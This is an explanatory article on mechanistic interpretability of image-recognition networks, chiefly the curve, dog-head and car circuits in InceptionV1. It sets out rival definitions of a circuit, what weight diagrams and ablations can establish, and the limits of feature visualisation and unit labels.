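# Circuits in vision networks: how groups of units detect objects, and whether predictions depend on them

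## What is a circuit in an image-recognition network?

An image-recognition network is a program that names what a photograph shows. It contains thousands of small pattern detectors arranged in layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. A circuit is a set of these detectors in successive layers, together with the connections between them, that researchers credit with one identifiable job, such as detecting a dog's head. The study of circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by its internal computations as well as its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, traces its modern foundations to work on vision networks from 2017 to 2020 and describes its standards as still evolving. Researchers have not settled, for example, what they must show before crediting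 a group of detectors with a job.

### From pixels to class scores

An image-recognition network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. InceptionV1, the network in which researchers found the best-known circuits, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue.

The basic operation on this grid is convolution, which uses a filter, a small grid of numbers called weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this at each position until the filter has covered the image. Suppose a filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On an even grey patch, the products add up to 0. On a patch that is dark on the left (value 0) and bright on the right (value 1), the sum is 3, and on its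 mirror image the sum is −3. So this filter detects vertical edges whose bright side is on the right.

The network then passes the sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The mirror-image edge now gives 0. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to one weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

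One such filter, applied at every position, is a unit (many papers say "channel" or "neuron"), and the number it outputs at a given position is its activation there. From the second layer on, a unit reads the activations of the layer below instead of colours, and it has a separate small grid of weights for each unit it reads from. For unit j at position (x, y):

a_j(x, y) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_(u,v) w_ij(u, v) · a_i(x+u, y+v))

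Here i indexes the units of the layer below, (u, v) indexes the cells of the filter, and b_j is a constant. The grid of weights w_ij is the entire direct connection from unit i to unit j. Activity in unit i at a given relative position excites unit j if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Much of the research on circuits consists of examining these grids.

Between some layers, the network also shrinks the picture by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so later units respond to larger regions of the photograph. At the end, it averages each remaining unit over all positions, and a last layer computes a weighted sum of those averages for each class. These sums are the logits, or raw class scores. The softmax formula then turns the logits z into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_m exp(z_m). *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article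 on picturing what units detect, treats a logit as the evidence for a class and notes that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the logits of its rivals. Switching off part of a network can therefore appear to have different effects depending on whether the experimenter measures logits or probabilities.

A training procedure sets the weights, which start out random. It works through labelled photographs, calculates which small change to each weight would make the correct label more probable, and makes that change. The photographs usually come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard set, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with one label per image. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the set now has 120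 breeds and no class called simply "dog". Nearly one class in eight is a dog breed, which helps to explain why so many well-known circuits concern dogs. The labels do not mention heads, snouts or fur, so any unit that detects them came to do so as a by-product of training on the breed names.

### InceptionV1 and its layers

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, which set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. Far better classifiers have since replaced it in practice, but circuits researchers still study it because much is already known about its units.

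The network has 22 layers with weights. The first few are ordinary convolutions, followed by nine Inception modules. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel and joins their outputs into one list of units. Szegedy and colleagues labelled the modules 3a to 5b, and circuits researchers add the prefix "mixed".

| Module | Grid of positions | Units |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
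| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

The much-studied curve detectors are in layer mixed3b, and a car detector is in mixed4c. Units are named by layer and number, so 4e:55 is unit 55 of mixed4e.

To save computation, Szegedy and colleagues put a layer of one-by-one filters in front of the larger ones, which combines the many incoming units into fewer. Two units in successive modules may therefore be connected by two steps with a ReLU between them, rather than by the single step in the formula above. In *Zoom In*, the essay that launched the study of circuits in this network, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the two steps into a single grid and accept that this leaves out the ReLU. Their pictures of weights are good approximations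 to what the network computes.

Researchers often use two tools to find out what a unit detects. Feature visualisation generates an image by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation as high as possible. Top-activating images are the real photographs, usually from ImageNet, on which the unit's activation is highest. Researchers look for what those photographs share, but a shared item, such as grass behind dogs, may only appear alongside what activates the unit.

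### Rival definitions

Researchers use "circuit" in at least three senses, and evidence that establishes a circuit in one sense can leave it wide open in another.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of some of its features (the nodes) and the weights between them (the links). A feature may be a single unit or a weighted combination of units in one layer. Olah and colleagues allow combinations because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Many of the circuits they study have fewer than a dozen features.

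To support a claim about a circuit in this sense, a researcher shows what each feature responds to and then checks whether the weights between the features make sense. If one unit detects car windows and a later one detects cars, the grid of weights between them should be positive near the top, where a car's windows are. Olah and colleagues regard such claims as falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. But their definition doesn't require a circuit to affect the class scores. A circuit could detect dog heads very well and still barely change the scores, because the last layers multiply its output by almost zero. Weights are also the same for every photograph, but a large weight has no effect on photographs where the unit it comes from outputs zero.

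Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, define a circuit as a subgraph that takes information from the input and builds an intermediate representation, which "later affects the output distribution". To find the circuit for a concept, they run the network on examples of that concept and estimate how strongly each unit's activation influences units in the next layer. The circuit therefore depends on the examples as well as on the weights. Testing a circuit requires an intervention. If the circuit is complete, zeroing it should leave the network unable to represent the concept. A convincing result would also show that the network still recognises other things. Rajaram and colleagues do not require a circuit to account for most of some output behaviour, because they want to study visual features that have no corresponding output, such as snouts and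 dog heads, which are not ImageNet classes.

The remaining definition is based on behaviour: a circuit is the smallest part of the network that can still perform a given task. This definition comes from research on language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out which of two named people receives a gift in a sentence. They looked for the subgraph responsible for this behaviour and tested it by knocking out everything else. By their criteria, a good circuit performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contains every part the model uses for the task (completeness) and contains nothing irrelevant (minimality). Their circuit of 26 components did well on these criteria but failed the hardest tests.

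Recent work on vision has largely adopted this approach. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits as "minimal subnetworks responsible for specific behaviors" and gives the hypothetical example of a crocodile circuit with filters for scales, sharp teeth and long snouts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as M(whole network) − M(circuit alone) ≤ ε, where M is a measure of performance such as accuracy and ε is the largest acceptable loss. It studies vision transformers, a newer design than the convolutional network, and builds circuits from connections. It argues that a list of important units doesn't show how information passes between them.

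"Smallest" turns out to be slippery too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four meanings with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components feed an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network as a whole simply outputs x₂. Now look for the smallest part that does the same:

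- {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} works, and at least one removal (v₁) breaks it. Hadad and colleagues call this quasi-minimal.
- {v₁, v₂, v₃} works, and any single removal breaks it, which makes it locally minimal. Yet removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm.
- {v₂, v₄} works, and no smaller part of it does, so it is subset-minimal.
- {v₁} works, and nothing smaller exists anywhere in the network. This is cardinally minimal.

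The last two circuits have no component in common, yet both reproduce the network exactly, so a circuit that a researcher finds for a behaviour may not be the only one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) do not require circuits to be minimal, because finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable, and they accept that circuits are then not unique.

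### Four claims about a dog-head circuit

These definitions are based on four separate claims that someone might make about a group of units. For example, a researcher might trace the connections from units for eyes, snouts and fur to a unit for dog heads, as Olah and colleagues did in InceptionV1.

- **Response:** the units detect dog heads or their parts. High activations on many kinds of dog head, and low ones on lookalikes such as a fur rug, would show this.
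- **Influence:** the units act on one another. Changing the snout unit's activation and seeing the head unit change as the weights predict would show this.
- **Necessity:** the prediction fails without the circuit. Ablation, which means switching the units off, would show this if the network then misnamed dogs but went on naming teapots correctly.
- **Sufficiency:** the circuit is enough for the prediction. Switching off everything outside it and finding that the network still names the dogs would show this.

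Even the most modest claim about a unit, that it responds to a particular feature, is easy to get wrong. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in layer mixed4a whose generated image looks like the top of a dog's head. More varied generated images suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it most included a spoon of much the same colour and texture as dog fur.

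Showing that units respond to the same object does not show that they influence each other, or that they are necessary or sufficient for the network's prediction. Two units can respond to the same dogs because both receive input from a common source, with no influence on each other. A unit that detects dog heads can drive later units and still be unnecessary if ears and coat are enough to identify the breed. The edge detectors in the first layers are presumably necessary for identifying dogs, since nearly everything passes through them, but they are not sufficient on their own. If a network has two routes to the same answer, each may be sufficient and neither necessary. Wang and colleagues found such redundancy in the language model GPT-2 small, where backup components take over a job only when the regular ones are disabled.

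In these terms, the weight-based definition of Olah and colleagues requires response and influence. Rajaram and colleagues also require an effect on the output. This is close to necessity but weaker, since changing a circuit can shift the class scores without making the prediction fail. The behaviour-preserving definition requires sufficiency. If the circuit must also be minimal, each member is necessary when the circuit runs alone, but may not be necessary in the intact network, where backups are available.

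Claims that a circuit is necessary or sufficient must also specify which behaviour they concern. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which look nearly alike. If ablating the dog-head circuit changes the prediction from "Siberian husky" to "Eskimo dog", the network has lost some detail about breeds, whereas a change to "snowplow" means it no longer recognises the dog. Accuracy does not distinguish between these two errors.

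## How does one network build detectors for curves, dog heads and cars?

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues described three circuits in InceptionV1, for curves, dog heads and cars, which they had worked out from the network's weights. They found regular patterns in the weights between hidden layers, where they had expected a mess. The patterns made sense once they knew what the connected units responded to. Two later articles examined the curve circuit in detail, but the evidence for the dog-head and car circuits is mostly a few diagrams of weights.

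### Curves

A curve detector in layer mixed3b responds to an arc that faces a particular direction and has a radius of about 60 pixels. The layer has ten of these units, each for a different direction. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier in the network.

An early curve unit connects to a late one through a five-by-five grid of weights. When both units respond to curves facing the same way, the large positive weights form the arc that the late unit detects, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. A small curve therefore raises the late unit's activation wherever it runs along the larger arc. Olah and colleagues call this looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

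Here is such a grid with invented numbers:

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

The sum is 5 if the early unit has an activation of 1 at all five marked positions, 3 if the arc breaks off after three of them, and 0 if five small curves lie scattered over the unmarked positions. The late unit therefore responds to small curves only when they line up into a bigger one.

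The early unit for the opposite direction has negative weights along the arc. If these are all −1, a rippled texture that excites both early units at all five positions gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the late unit does not respond.

This inhibition may also explain a difference between the layers. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the early units in mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the wrong way, a secondary response it calls an echo. The units in mixed3b have no echo. If the echo is 0.2, small curves facing the wrong way at the five positions contribute 5 × 0.2 = 1 through the early unit that responds to them weakly, and −5 through the early unit that detects them. The sum is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0.

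The ten curve units all have versions of the same wiring. If one late unit faces a quarter-turn away from another, its grids are roughly the other's grids after a quarter-turn. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this kind of symmetry as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the connection from unit a to unit b, and T replaces a unit with its rotated counterpart. They call it equivariance: rotating the image has the same effect as exchanging the units. They illustrate it with four curve detectors at right angles to one another, and they say openly that they picked these four because their weights are unusually clean. Real families are less tidy. The ten units in mixed3b leave gaps between the directions they cover, and *Curve Detectors* describes further units, each responding to two directions, that help to fill them.

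Large-curve detectors in mixed3b feed large-circle detectors in mixed4a, through the same pattern of weights that connects smaller curve detectors to a small-circle detector two layers earlier. Some curve units in mixed4a begin to detect objects. The photographs that activate unit 4a:406 show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, although the unit at first looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with some odd extra responses.

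#### Setting the weights by hand

If researchers understand how the network detects curves, they should be able to build a curve detector without training it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this by filling in the weights of a blank network themselves, using only ideas taken from InceptionV1. According to Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program wrote the weights for hundreds of units over five layers.

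The team then drew artificial curves with many radii and orientations and compared the two sets of detectors on them. According to *Curve Circuits*, the hand-set units "approximate the natural ones" across the range. Olah and colleagues had earlier written that such weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Neither phrase specifies how large the remaining difference is, which matters because the natural units are so sensitive. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift their activation by several standard deviations. A hand-set unit could match the broad shape of that response and miss much of the detail.

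Even so, this is the best evidence for any of the three circuits. It shows that the algorithm, as the researchers understand it, is enough to produce a curve detector, which looking at pictures of weights could not show. But it does not show that the algorithm is enough to produce a prediction, or that InceptionV1 gets its curve responses only this way, since two networks can respond alike to drawn arcs and differ on photographs.

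### Dog heads

The dog-head circuit is deeper. Olah and colleagues trace it through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. For three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The units that follow respond to a head facing either way.

At each step, the pathways inhibit each other: the left-facing unit in one layer has negative weights to the right-facing unit in the next, and the reverse. A toy version with invented weights shows what this does. Let L and R be the activations of the left-facing and right-facing units in one layer. In the next layer,

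left = max(0, L − R)
right = max(0, R − L)

and the final unit computes head = left + right.

A left-facing dog will probably excite the right-facing unit a little too, since both units respond to eyes and fur. Say L = 1 and R = 0.4. Then left = 0.6, right = 0 and head = 0.6, so the network has kept only the stronger interpretation. The mirror image also gives head = 0.6, so the final unit treats the two directions alike. But if L and R are both 1 at the same place, the final unit gets 0, whereas a simple "left or right" rule would give a high value. Olah and colleagues therefore say the circuit has some of the character of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two things is true.

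The position of the parts also matters. Mixed4b has units for a head with a neck, again in left-facing and right-facing versions. A dog facing left has its head to the left of its neck, so a head excites the left-facing unit only when it is on that side. Position matters too in the final step, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". The region where a left-facing head excites the final unit extends from the centre in one direction, and the region for a right-facing head extends in another. A snout in the centre therefore contributes to the unit's response whichever way the head faces.

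A simpler unit that added up eyes, snout and fur regardless of their positions would also respond to heads facing either way, without needing separate pathways. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found the more elaborate arrangement. However, they add in a footnote that eyes, snouts and other parts also influence the later head units directly, bypassing the left and right pathways. So the network has both arrangements, and the diagram of the mirrored pathways doesn't show how much those pathways contribute. If the direct connections are strong, removing the pathways might have little effect.

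Mirrored pairs are common at this depth. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues report that in the middle layers, rotated families become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become more prominent, presumably because dogs in photographs face left and right but are rarely upside down. In one such pair, one unit responds to a person on the left of an animal and the other to a person on the right. Person detectors excite each unit on the side where the person should appear and inhibit it on the other side. Other units, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it on the person's side.

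### Cars

The car detector is unit 447 of mixed4c. Olah and colleagues show it with three inputs from the previous layer. Windows excite the unit in the upper part of its filter, and wheels in the lower part.

In this example with invented weights, the filter for windows has weights of +1 in its top row, 0 in its middle row and −1 in its bottom row. The filter for wheels has −1, 0 and +1 in the same rows. Each picture below contains at most one patch of windows or one wheel in any row, and each patch or wheel gives the matching input unit an activation of 1 at its position.

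| Picture | Windows contribute | Wheels contribute | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car: windows above, wheel below | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Upside-down car: wheel above, windows below | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Cart: wheel below, no windows | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| House front: windows above and below | +1 − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upside-down car has the same parts as the upright one but scores 0. A unit that only counted windows and wheels would have given both cars a 2. The cart still scores 1, but the network can correct this with the constant b_j that it adds to each sum. With a constant of −1, the upright car scores 1 and everything else in the table scores 0, so the unit responds only when both parts are in the right places.

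A diagram of three hand-picked inputs may not be representative of the others. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) partly checked this in *Visualizing Weights*. At each position in a car unit's filter, they took the weights from all the input units together and generated an image to match that combination. The images broadly show windows above and wheels below, so the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of three inputs. The article acknowledges that if one position responds to several very different things, a single image will not show them all.

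The network has a dedicated car unit in mixed4c, but in the next layer, mixed4d, it spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

### What do the weights prove?

When two units are directly connected, the weights between them are about the best possible evidence that one influences the other, because the weights are the computation. If the window filter has a weight of +1 in its top row, raising the window activation there by 1 raises the car unit's sum by 1 in any photograph. The car unit's activation also rises, provided the sum is above zero. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable and must work hard just to find out which cells connect to which.

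The connections in these diagrams are mostly not direct, however. Many of them run through a bottleneck, the layer of one-by-one filters in front of the larger ones. Let A_ik be the weight from unit i to bottleneck unit k, and B_kj(u, v) the weight from there to unit j at position (u, v) of the filter. The grids in the diagrams are the products

W_ij(u, v) = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj(u, v)

The product is accurate only where the omitted ReLU would make no difference, that is, where the bottleneck unit's sum is positive anyway.

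Multiplying weights across layers can give a badly misleading result, as the toy dog circuit shows. The left-facing unit L affects the final head unit along two routes, and the products of the weights are +1 through "left" and −1 through "right". These add up to 0, and the same happens for R. A diagram of the products would therefore show that neither unit affects the head unit, although each of them alone can drive it from 0 to 1. The difference comes from the ReLU, which the products leave out.

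Voss and colleagues found a real case of this. Unit 345 of mixed3b responds to boundaries between objects. One cue for a boundary is a change from fine texture to smooth, as when a sharp animal stands in front of a blurred lawn, and the unit responds to the change in either direction. It gets this information from units that each detect one direction, and those units depend strongly on unit 89 of the layer conv2d2. Yet in the multiplied-out weights, unit 89 appears to have almost no influence on the boundary unit, because its positive and negative effects cancel.

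That example multiplies across a whole layer of meaningful units, while the curve diagrams skip only a bottleneck, so their error may well be smaller. Voss and colleagues also have a decent reason to skip it, because bottleneck units pack so much into so few numbers that many are polysemantic, and including them would make the diagrams harder to read. One remedy for the error is to calculate the effect of one unit on another for a particular photograph, with every ReLU in place. This loses the main advantage of weights, which is that they hold for all photographs at once.

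Circuit diagrams can leave out most of the weights. A five-by-five filter in mixed3b that reads from all 256 units of mixed3a has 6,400 multiplied-out weights, and a diagram with ten inputs shows 250 of them, or about 4%. Researchers sensibly choose the largest, but small weights can add up. In the car example, 200 neglected contributions of −0.01 each would cancel the upright car's score of 2. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much researchers miss by ignoring small weights, and suspect that these weights could contribute to polysemantic units. Olah and colleagues likewise say that the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

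One way to find out is to delete the small weights and check whether the unit still behaves the same. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) does this by keeping only the weights that a chosen unit needs to preserve its activations. It says the 2020 diagrams give "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. That seems fair for the dog head and car diagrams, but for curves the hand-set network goes further.

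Interpreting weights also requires knowing what the units at both ends respond to. Without that knowledge, a researcher can't tell whether a grid of positive weights concerns windows or wheels. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The units they understood less well were therefore concentrated in the middle and late layers, where the object detectors are.

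Few studies directly compare reading a network's weights with intervening on the network as it runs. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) does so in a small transformer, a different kind of network that processes sequences. It maps which first-layer components feed which second-layer components, once from the weights and once by switching components off or holding their outputs fixed. The strongest connections appeared in both maps, but the map from the weights was much noisier. If the same holds for convolutional networks, the large weights in the 2020 diagrams probably reflect real connections, and the smaller ones are less reliable.

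The three circuits end at units for curves, dog heads and a car, in layers well before the output. Olah and colleagues did not measure how removing any of these circuits changes the class scores. Of the four claims, the weights support influence between units. They also support response indirectly, because a unit with windows above and wheels below in its filter is more plausibly a car detector. They don't show whether the circuits are necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

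### The test that never appeared

Olah and colleagues wrote that they would test their account of the dog-head circuit in a later article by editing the circuit's weights and checking whether the network changed as their theory predicted. Distill, the online journal that ran the series, lists nine articles in it, and none reports this test.

The closest thing to a published test is one slide in Olah's 2020 talk, where he reported that removing the unit that detects a right-facing head with a neck made the network misclassify animals facing right.

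This is evidence for necessity, and it is stronger because the circuit diagram predicts errors on one side only, whereas a vague theory that the unit is "something to do with dogs" would predict errors on dogs in general. The result also shows that, for these photographs, the direct connections from eyes and snouts to the later head units were not enough to make up for the loss.

But the slide gives no error rates and no results for animals facing left. Nor does it identify the wrong answers, so a reader can't tell whether the network confused one breed with another or stopped recognising a dog at all. The missing experiment would be easy to run. It would remove the right-facing unit and compare the network's accuracy on photographs of dogs with its accuracy on mirrored copies. Each pair has the same dog, background and lighting, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the direction.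 Repeating the test with the left-facing unit removed instead would show whether the pattern reverses.

### Do other networks build the same circuits?

All three circuits come from one network, InceptionV1, with one set of weights. If another network trained on the same photographs detected cars quite differently, the findings about the car circuit would apply to little beyond InceptionV1.

Olah and colleagues suspected that similar circuits form in many different networks, but described their evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and units that detect a change from fine to smooth texture, in several other network designs, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. These units also formed in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and formed repeatedly when the team trained plain convolutional networks from scratch. This evidence covers only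 low-level features, and there was nothing comparable for dog heads or cars.

They also wrote that proper evidence would first have to show that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, appear in many networks. For example, a unit for fur and a unit for dog bodies will be active on much the same photographs, but they detect different things. Researchers would then have to find the same pattern of weights between the matching units in each network. The team planned a third article on curve detectors that would compare them across models, but Distill's list does not include it.

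Later in 2020, for the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues trained a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1. They forced half the units to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond the same way regardless of rotation. If curve detectors and related units are rotated copies of one feature, a network with this symmetry built in should learn them too. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the team did find counterparts of the curve detectors, the boundary detectors and the units for fur parting in a given direction.

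The team counts this as a successful prediction, and it is one, because nothing in the design required those particular features. But the test has limits. The network learned from the same photographs as InceptionV1 and had a similar layout, and the team admits that its accuracy was abysmal because they made no effort to tune it. The rotated copies are not evidence for the prediction, because the design imposed them. Finding matching units also meets only the first half of the team's own standard.

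Later work on other networks gives some support for the mirrored structure of the dog-head circuit. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* tested trained networks on images of three-dimensional objects from many angles. For faces and other left-right symmetric objects, units in the late layers responded similarly to a view and its mirror image. In the paper's explanation, learning to tell such objects apart gives the middle layers responses that flip when the image flips, and pooling these responses over positions then produces units that respond the same way to both versions. This resembles how mirrored pathways lead to a common head unit in InceptionV1, although InceptionV1 combines the pathways through learned weights and not just through pooling.

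There may be a mathematical reason to expect matching left and right units in other networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about networks whose overall behaviour respects a symmetry, such as a classifier that gives a photograph and its mirror image the same scores. Under a condition on how far the network's behaviour determines its weights, some choice of weights produces the same behaviour with every layer also respecting the symmetry. Matching left and right units are one way for a layer to do that. The theorem assumes an exact symmetry, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs will usually have only an approximate one. It also concerns only symmetry, so it gives no reason to expect other networks to build car detectors from window and wheel detectors.

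## What does each unit in a circuit respond to?

Researchers choose the labels in a circuit diagram. If the "window" unit in the car circuit actually responds to any dark, glossy rectangle, the explanation of how the network recognises a car is wrong, even though every weight in the diagram is correct.

### How researchers label a unit

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that InceptionV1's curve detectors really detect curves. Three depend on the circuit: the weights that feed the units, the later units that use them, and a copy of the circuit with weights set by hand. The other four rely only on what the units respond to, so they also apply to units whose connections nobody has traced.

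The quickest test is to look at the photographs that activate a unit most. However, an item these photographs share may only accompany the real trigger. The photographs also show only the unit's strongest responses, so Olah and colleagues looked at photographs that activated the curve detectors moderately, and found less perfect curves or curves turned slightly away from the preferred direction. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, made this check systematic by splitting the range between zero and the highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampling photographs at random from each.

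Feature visualisation helps to separate what activates a unit from what only appears alongside it. The procedure changes pixels only in ways that raise the unit's activation, so a curve in the result means that curves raise the activation. This is causal evidence only about how the image affects the unit, since the procedure does not use the class scores.

Synthetic stimuli give more control, because a researcher can draw curves and vary the direction, radius or background while keeping everything else fixed. The curve detectors respond only near the expected direction, and they do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Synthetic images of objects take more work to make, but Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles.

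The remaining test is to rotate a photograph that activates one curve detector. As the photograph turns, that unit's activation falls and the activation of the unit for the next direction rises. This shows that the two units detect the same shape at different angles. The test needs a family of related units, so there is no obvious way to apply it to a single car detector.

*Curve Detectors* divides the claim that a unit detects curves into three parts. Causality means that the unit responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them, and the article relies on visualisation to show this. Generality means that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and the best evidence for this comes from drawn stimuli. Purity means that the unit has no meaningful second function. This is the hardest part to establish because every test could miss a rare second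 trigger, and Olah and colleagues concede that their seven arguments don't fully exclude one.

### Can people predict a unit's activation from pictures?

Anyone who knows what excites a unit should be able to predict how the unit's response will change when part of a photograph is covered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with 323 people recruited online.

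The team sampled units from nine layers of InceptionV1. For each unit, they took a photograph that strongly activated it and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

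Each participant worked with one type of reference image, except for a control group that saw none. Some saw nine generated images for the unit, some saw the nine photographs that activated it most, and some saw a mixture. Another group saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The team also scored simple rules that use no information about the unit.

| Aid or rule | Correct answers |
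|---|---|
| Generated images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixture or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63 ± 1% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With generated images, people scored 17 percentage points above chance, but they could get 10 of those points without knowing anything about the unit, because covering the main object usually lowers the activation whatever the unit detects. People also did no better with generated images than with ordinary photographs, although generated images are supposed to isolate the cause of the response. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruits.

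The experiment is limited partly by the size of the square, which can cover several parts of an object at once. People also did better when the two copies differed more in activation, and scores varied between units, with many close to chance and a few far above it. The team chose units at random, whereas circuit diagrams usually feature units that researchers already find clear. I would therefore hesitate to trust labels that someone assigned to thousands of units by glancing at pictures. The result is much weaker evidence about the curve detectors, because their label also rests on drawn stimuli and weights.

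### When generated images mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a generated image can completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. They altered trained networks so that the generated images showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks still classified photographs almost exactly as before. In an altered InceptionV1, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, they made the generated images for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy. This is possible because generated images differ so much from photographs that a network can process the two differently.

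Sabotage is rarely a concern in research on circuits, so the team also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated images for the class units in the last layer, where it is clear what each unit stands for, and compared how the earlier layers responded to these images and to photographs. A score of 1 means that a generated cat and a photographed cat produce activations as similar as two photographs of cats do, and a score of 0 means that the activations are no more similar than those for photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

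A generated image of a cat can therefore activate the "cat" output by a different path through the network than a real one, which is a problem for using such images to explain the middle layers. But the test covered only images generated for the last layer. An image generated for a curve detector in mixed3b passes through far fewer layers to reach that unit, so its path may differ less from that of a real image.

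Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general theoretical argument. A perfect visualisation shows the image that gives a unit its highest activation, and perhaps also the one that gives the lowest. Suppose one unit's activation equals the brightness x of a single spot, and another's equals x²⁰. Both reach their maximum of 1 at x = 1 and their minimum of 0 at x = 0, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.9 the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.12. They prove that for neural networks in general, no way of reading such images guarantees better predictions than always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations.

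The theorem concerns guarantees, so it leaves open whether visualisation is more reliable for the units that training produces. It also assumes that the researcher has only the extremes of activation, which is why sampling photographs at all levels is so useful. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisation useful for exploration, but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend combining it with photographs, though they note that people can manipulate that evidence too.

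*VITAL* (2025) makes the generated images more realistic by matching their statistics to those of real photographs. In two user studies, people found the results more interpretable than images from earlier methods. This helps with the problem that Zimmermann and colleagues measured, but it doesn't remove the theoretical one, because a clearer picture of what excites a unit most still doesn't show what causes its weaker responses.

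### Units with several meanings

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so even perfect pictures would not give every unit a single label. The images generated for unit 4e:55, for example, contain whiskered cat faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues see no subtle property that they share.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a clue to how units come to respond to several unrelated things. In the car circuit, the network first builds a unit for cars alone, then spreads the car signal over units that detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition and suggests that it lets the network store more features than it has units.

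An invented example shows how this could work. Three units store four features:

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Husky | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A later layer can recover the features with

car = max(0, A + B + C − 1)
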